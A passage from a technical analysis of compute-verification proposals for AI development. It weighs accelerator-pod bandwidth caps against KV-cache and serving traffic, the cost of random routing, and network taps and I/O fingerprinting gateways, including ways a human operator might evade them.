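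That would still be a large obstacle, but Lucid's minimum is less safe than it appears. If two unproven techniques work, the analysis puts the slowdown at only 140 times, or about 60 with the lower peak speed. A cap of 10 Gb/s would divide every figure by ten. The result also depends on who decides which pods share a router, because an operator who controlled this could avoid most of the effect of random routing. Lucid recommends that an auditor assign the pods at random and reshuffle them periodically.

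### KV caches and the cap

Lucid's traffic estimate assumes that the pod that reads a prompt also writes the answer. Many services now separate these phases. If prefill and decode were in different pods, each prompt's KV cache would have to pass through the cap. At DeepSeek-V3's cache size of about 70 KB per token, a pod that read prompts at Lucid's maximum speed would send

450,000 tokens/s × 70 KB = 32 GB/s,

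about 250 times the cap. Other models' caches would also exceed it:

| What leaves the prefill pod | Size per prompt token | Traffic | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4 bytes | 1.8 MB/s | 1/70 |
| Cache like that of Moonshot's internal hybrid | 20 KB | 9 GB/s | 70 times |
| Cache like that of Qwen3.5-397B | 29 KB | 13 GB/s | 105 times |
| Cache like that of DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 32 GB/s | 250 times |
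| Cache like that of Llama-3-70B | 328 KB | 147 GB/s | 1,200 times |

To fit under the cap at this speed, a cache could take up no more than 278 bytes per token.

The speed of 450,000 tokens per second is probably too high, because Lucid's prefill estimate uses the same peak of 720 petaflops. At half of 324 petaflops, the rack would read about 200,000 tokens per second, and a cache like DeepSeek-V3's would need 14 GB/s, still more than 110 times the cap. The cache size is also a stand-in, since Anthropic has not published Fable's design. Even the smallest cache in the table would have to shrink about 30-fold to fit under the cap at the lower speed.

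If the connection were otherwise idle, a single user would wait less time than these ratios suggest. At 125 MB/s, sending DeepSeek-V3's cache would take 2.2 seconds for a 4,000-token prompt and 37 seconds for the median coding context of 66,700 tokens. Under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap of 1 MB/s, sending even the shorter prompt's cache would take almost five minutes. Random routing would also prevent the prefill pod from choosing which decode pod receives the cache.

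Expert traffic would also exceed the cap if a replica were larger than a rack. DeepSeek's 144-accelerator decode unit would fill two of Lucid's pods, and the capped connection could carry the expert traffic for only a few dozen tokens per second across all users.

### Keeping prefill and decode in one pod

A defender of the cap could reasonably propose solving the KV cache problem by putting prefill and decode in the same pod. The cache then travels over the pod's uncapped internal network, and only text crosses the pod's edge. Cankaya's April 2026 research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, gives an example with older hardware, a unit of 256 Hopper accelerators in 32 servers, divided between prefill and decode in the same ratio as DeepSeek's service. With 26 servers on decode, the unit generates about 385,000 tokens per second.

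Most of the outgoing traffic is packaging. When a service sends an answer token by token, it wraps each one in a small message with an identifier, a timestamp and the model's name. Cankaya allows 250 bytes for each message:

385,000 × 250 bytes = 96 MB/s, or 0.77 Gb/s.

A unit more than three times as large as Lucid's pod would therefore still fit under a cap of 1 Gb/s. It would fit under 1 MB/s only if the operator moved the packaging outside the pod, in which case the answers alone would take 0.77 MB/s at two bytes per token.

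Real services already keep the phases this close together. Huawei's typical production setup uses 128 accelerators, and several published layouts for 72-accelerator racks put both phases in one rack. The cap would therefore allow some modern serving, but it would rule out layouts that operators choose for speed or cost.

One drawback is that operators would have less freedom to combine different hardware. Madhavan and colleagues list AMD's Helios and Amazon's Trainium3 as hardware for prefill, and the Cerebras CS-3, which is built around a wafer-sized chip, for decode. An operator combining these machines would need pods that contain both kinds. NVIDIA's Rubin and LPX racks would also have to share a pod when they divide attention and experts between them. These pods might span several racks, and the verifier would have to judge how much training each pod could do on its own.

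Giving up such combinations may not reduce throughput much. In Moonshot's case study, running prefill in a separate cluster raised throughput by about 15 percent at equal cost. Later hardware is more specialized, so the loss could be larger.

Small pods also make it harder to balance prefill and decode. If prompts become longer, a large service can assign more machines from anywhere in the data center to prefill, but a capped pod has only its own accelerators. If 64 of its 72 accelerators run one large decode copy, only eight remain for prefill. The operator can use smaller decode copies or switch accelerators between phases, but some will be idle when demand changes faster than the software can respond.

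Random routing may be the most serious drawback. An ordinary service reuses a coding agent's stored KV cache at each turn. Lucid assumes at least 100 pods behind each router, so a request would have at most a 1 percent chance of returning to the pod that holds its cache. Counting prefill tokens alone, a rack that reads 450,000 tokens per second could handle about 400 median coding steps per second if it read only the 1,100 new tokens in each step, but only about seven if it had to read all 66,700 tokens.

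The real difference would be smaller, because processing new tokens requires attention to earlier ones even when the cache is available, and decode also takes time. Pods could also store the cache for common prompt beginnings, such as a company's standard instructions. But agents would still repeat far more prefill than they do now. Fetching the cache from another pod would not help, because it would take 37 seconds under the cap, while the rack could process the text again in 0.15 seconds.

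Lucid includes the re-sent text in its bandwidth estimate and says that the effect of random routing on performance needs more research. It does not estimate how many additional accelerators a service would need. A verifier could avoid this need by dropping random routing, but the slowdown for training would then fall 16-fold. By Lucid's formula, it would be 24 times instead of 377, or about 11 times at the lower peak speed. In the case that sets Lucid's minimum, most of the slowdown therefore comes from random routing, which is also the part of the design that interferes most with serving agents.

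### Changes in training

Changes in training methods could also weaken a cap. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. Producing the attempts is inference, which can run at nearly full speed under a cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that limits might not work well against reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small fraction of the weights, and leave both for later research. Lucid excludes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning within a single pod from its claims. Low-communication training reduces the remaining traffic, and Lucid's estimates are least reassuring for models small enough for each pod to hold a full training copy. Those pods need to exchange only occasional updates, and the calculation for 60 trillion weights does not apply. Neither design shows how much a cap would slow a developer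 who combined reinforcement learning with low-communication methods, so a verifier should not assume that a limit for conventional pretraining covers other ways to improve a model.

### Network taps that record content

A bandwidth cap applies equally to KV cache and gradient traffic. Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, would let a verifier distinguish the two by content. In Cankaya's proposal, an optical splitter diverts a small part of the light in a fiber to the verifier's device. The device records the time and a hash of the data, and the operator keeps the data itself.

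Later, the verifier selects a random sample of the hashes. The operator has to produce the matching data and show that the declared work would have generated it. A separate, isolated cluster repeats the calculation, so the verifier can learn whether the results match without seeing the weights or users' conversations.

The result depends much less on traffic volume. A prefill pod that sends 32 GB/s would fail Lucid's cap, but its operator could show that the data is the KV cache that the declared model produces from the recorded prompts. If the pod instead sent the same volume of gradients, no declared serving job would reproduce them.

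Volume still affects how much a tap can record. Cankaya estimates that the connections leaving a 256-accelerator unit can carry about 205 Tb/s in total, far too much to store. The proposal therefore puts a splitter on every connection and uses an optical switch to select one at random. The operator cannot predict which connection the tap is recording, so any transfer may be sampled. To make samples easier to check, the operator would label each transfer with its job, layer and position in the text. For the busiest links, the tap might store the sampled data rather than only a hash, because even a tiny difference in a repeated calculation would change the hash.

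A small sample of traffic can be enough to detect training. At DeepSeek-V3's estimated rate of 1 GB/s per accelerator, 256 accelerators send about 5 TB of gradients in a 20-second step. If the tap recorded a random 0.01 percent of all traffic, it would capture about 0.5 GB of gradients per step on average. The much larger expert traffic would fill most of the sample, but it would not hide the gradients as it does in a total byte count.

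Cankaya's cost estimates depend on where the taps sit:

| Location | What the tap records | Cost as a share of the data center |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data center | All prompts, answers and management traffic | Less than 0.01% |
| Storage network | Hashes of all weights, training data and saved models that pass through | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Optical links between accelerators | Random samples of gradients, expert traffic and KV caches | 0.2 to 1.5% |

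For the first row, Cankaya multiplied the expected traffic of a 200,000-accelerator data center by 100 and still estimated equipment costs of $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for the whole facility. The estimates are calculations rather than costs from a working installation, and they cover parts but not the guards, cameras and inspections needed to stop an operator from bypassing the taps.

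The links between accelerators are the hardest to tap. A splitter works well on some kinds of optical fiber, but many existing clusters use a cheaper kind, and replacing it could cost about 1 percent of the data center's cost. Copper cables carry no light to split, so to tap the ones inside a 72-accelerator rack, a verifier would probably need help from the maker of the switches or of the chips that amplify the signal. Google's TPU pods can join more than 9,000 accelerators, and Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one without crossing a tap between pods. Bandwidth caps also do nothing about training inside a pod.

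Taps at the edge of the data center offer some protection in that case, because an operator eventually has to send instructions in and get results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that hashes everything passing through this edge. The gateway also rewrites unneeded details in the packets and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, which leaves fewer places for hidden messages. Each side can watch the other's components, so they do not have to agree on a chip that both trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

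The gateway would mainly prevent an operator from taking the results of secret work out of the data center, but it would not stop the work itself. The gateway also depends on repeating a model's calculations almost exactly. Because of small rounding differences between runs, the verifier must tolerate some mismatches, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 accelerators could leak about 40 Mb/s this way, enough to export a 1 TB model in less than three days. Software that makes every run identical would prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek already uses such software for its V4 models.

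Recording content also requires more trust than measuring its volume. The checking cluster has to handle secret weights and private conversations, even if no person sees them. A later working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), proposes that each side supply its own computers for the recalculation and that the sides compare the results. Lucid accepts that taps with recalculation can give stronger guarantees than its cap, but expects them to take longer to deploy, and presents the cap as a first phase.

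A verifier could also combine the two methods by capping most pods and giving some prefill pods a faster, tapped connection to decode pods. A tap that sampled 0.01 percent of the traffic on a 32 GB/s connection would record only about 3 MB/s. An operator could then keep its prefill and decode machines in separate pods, as long as the samples turned out to be KV caches.
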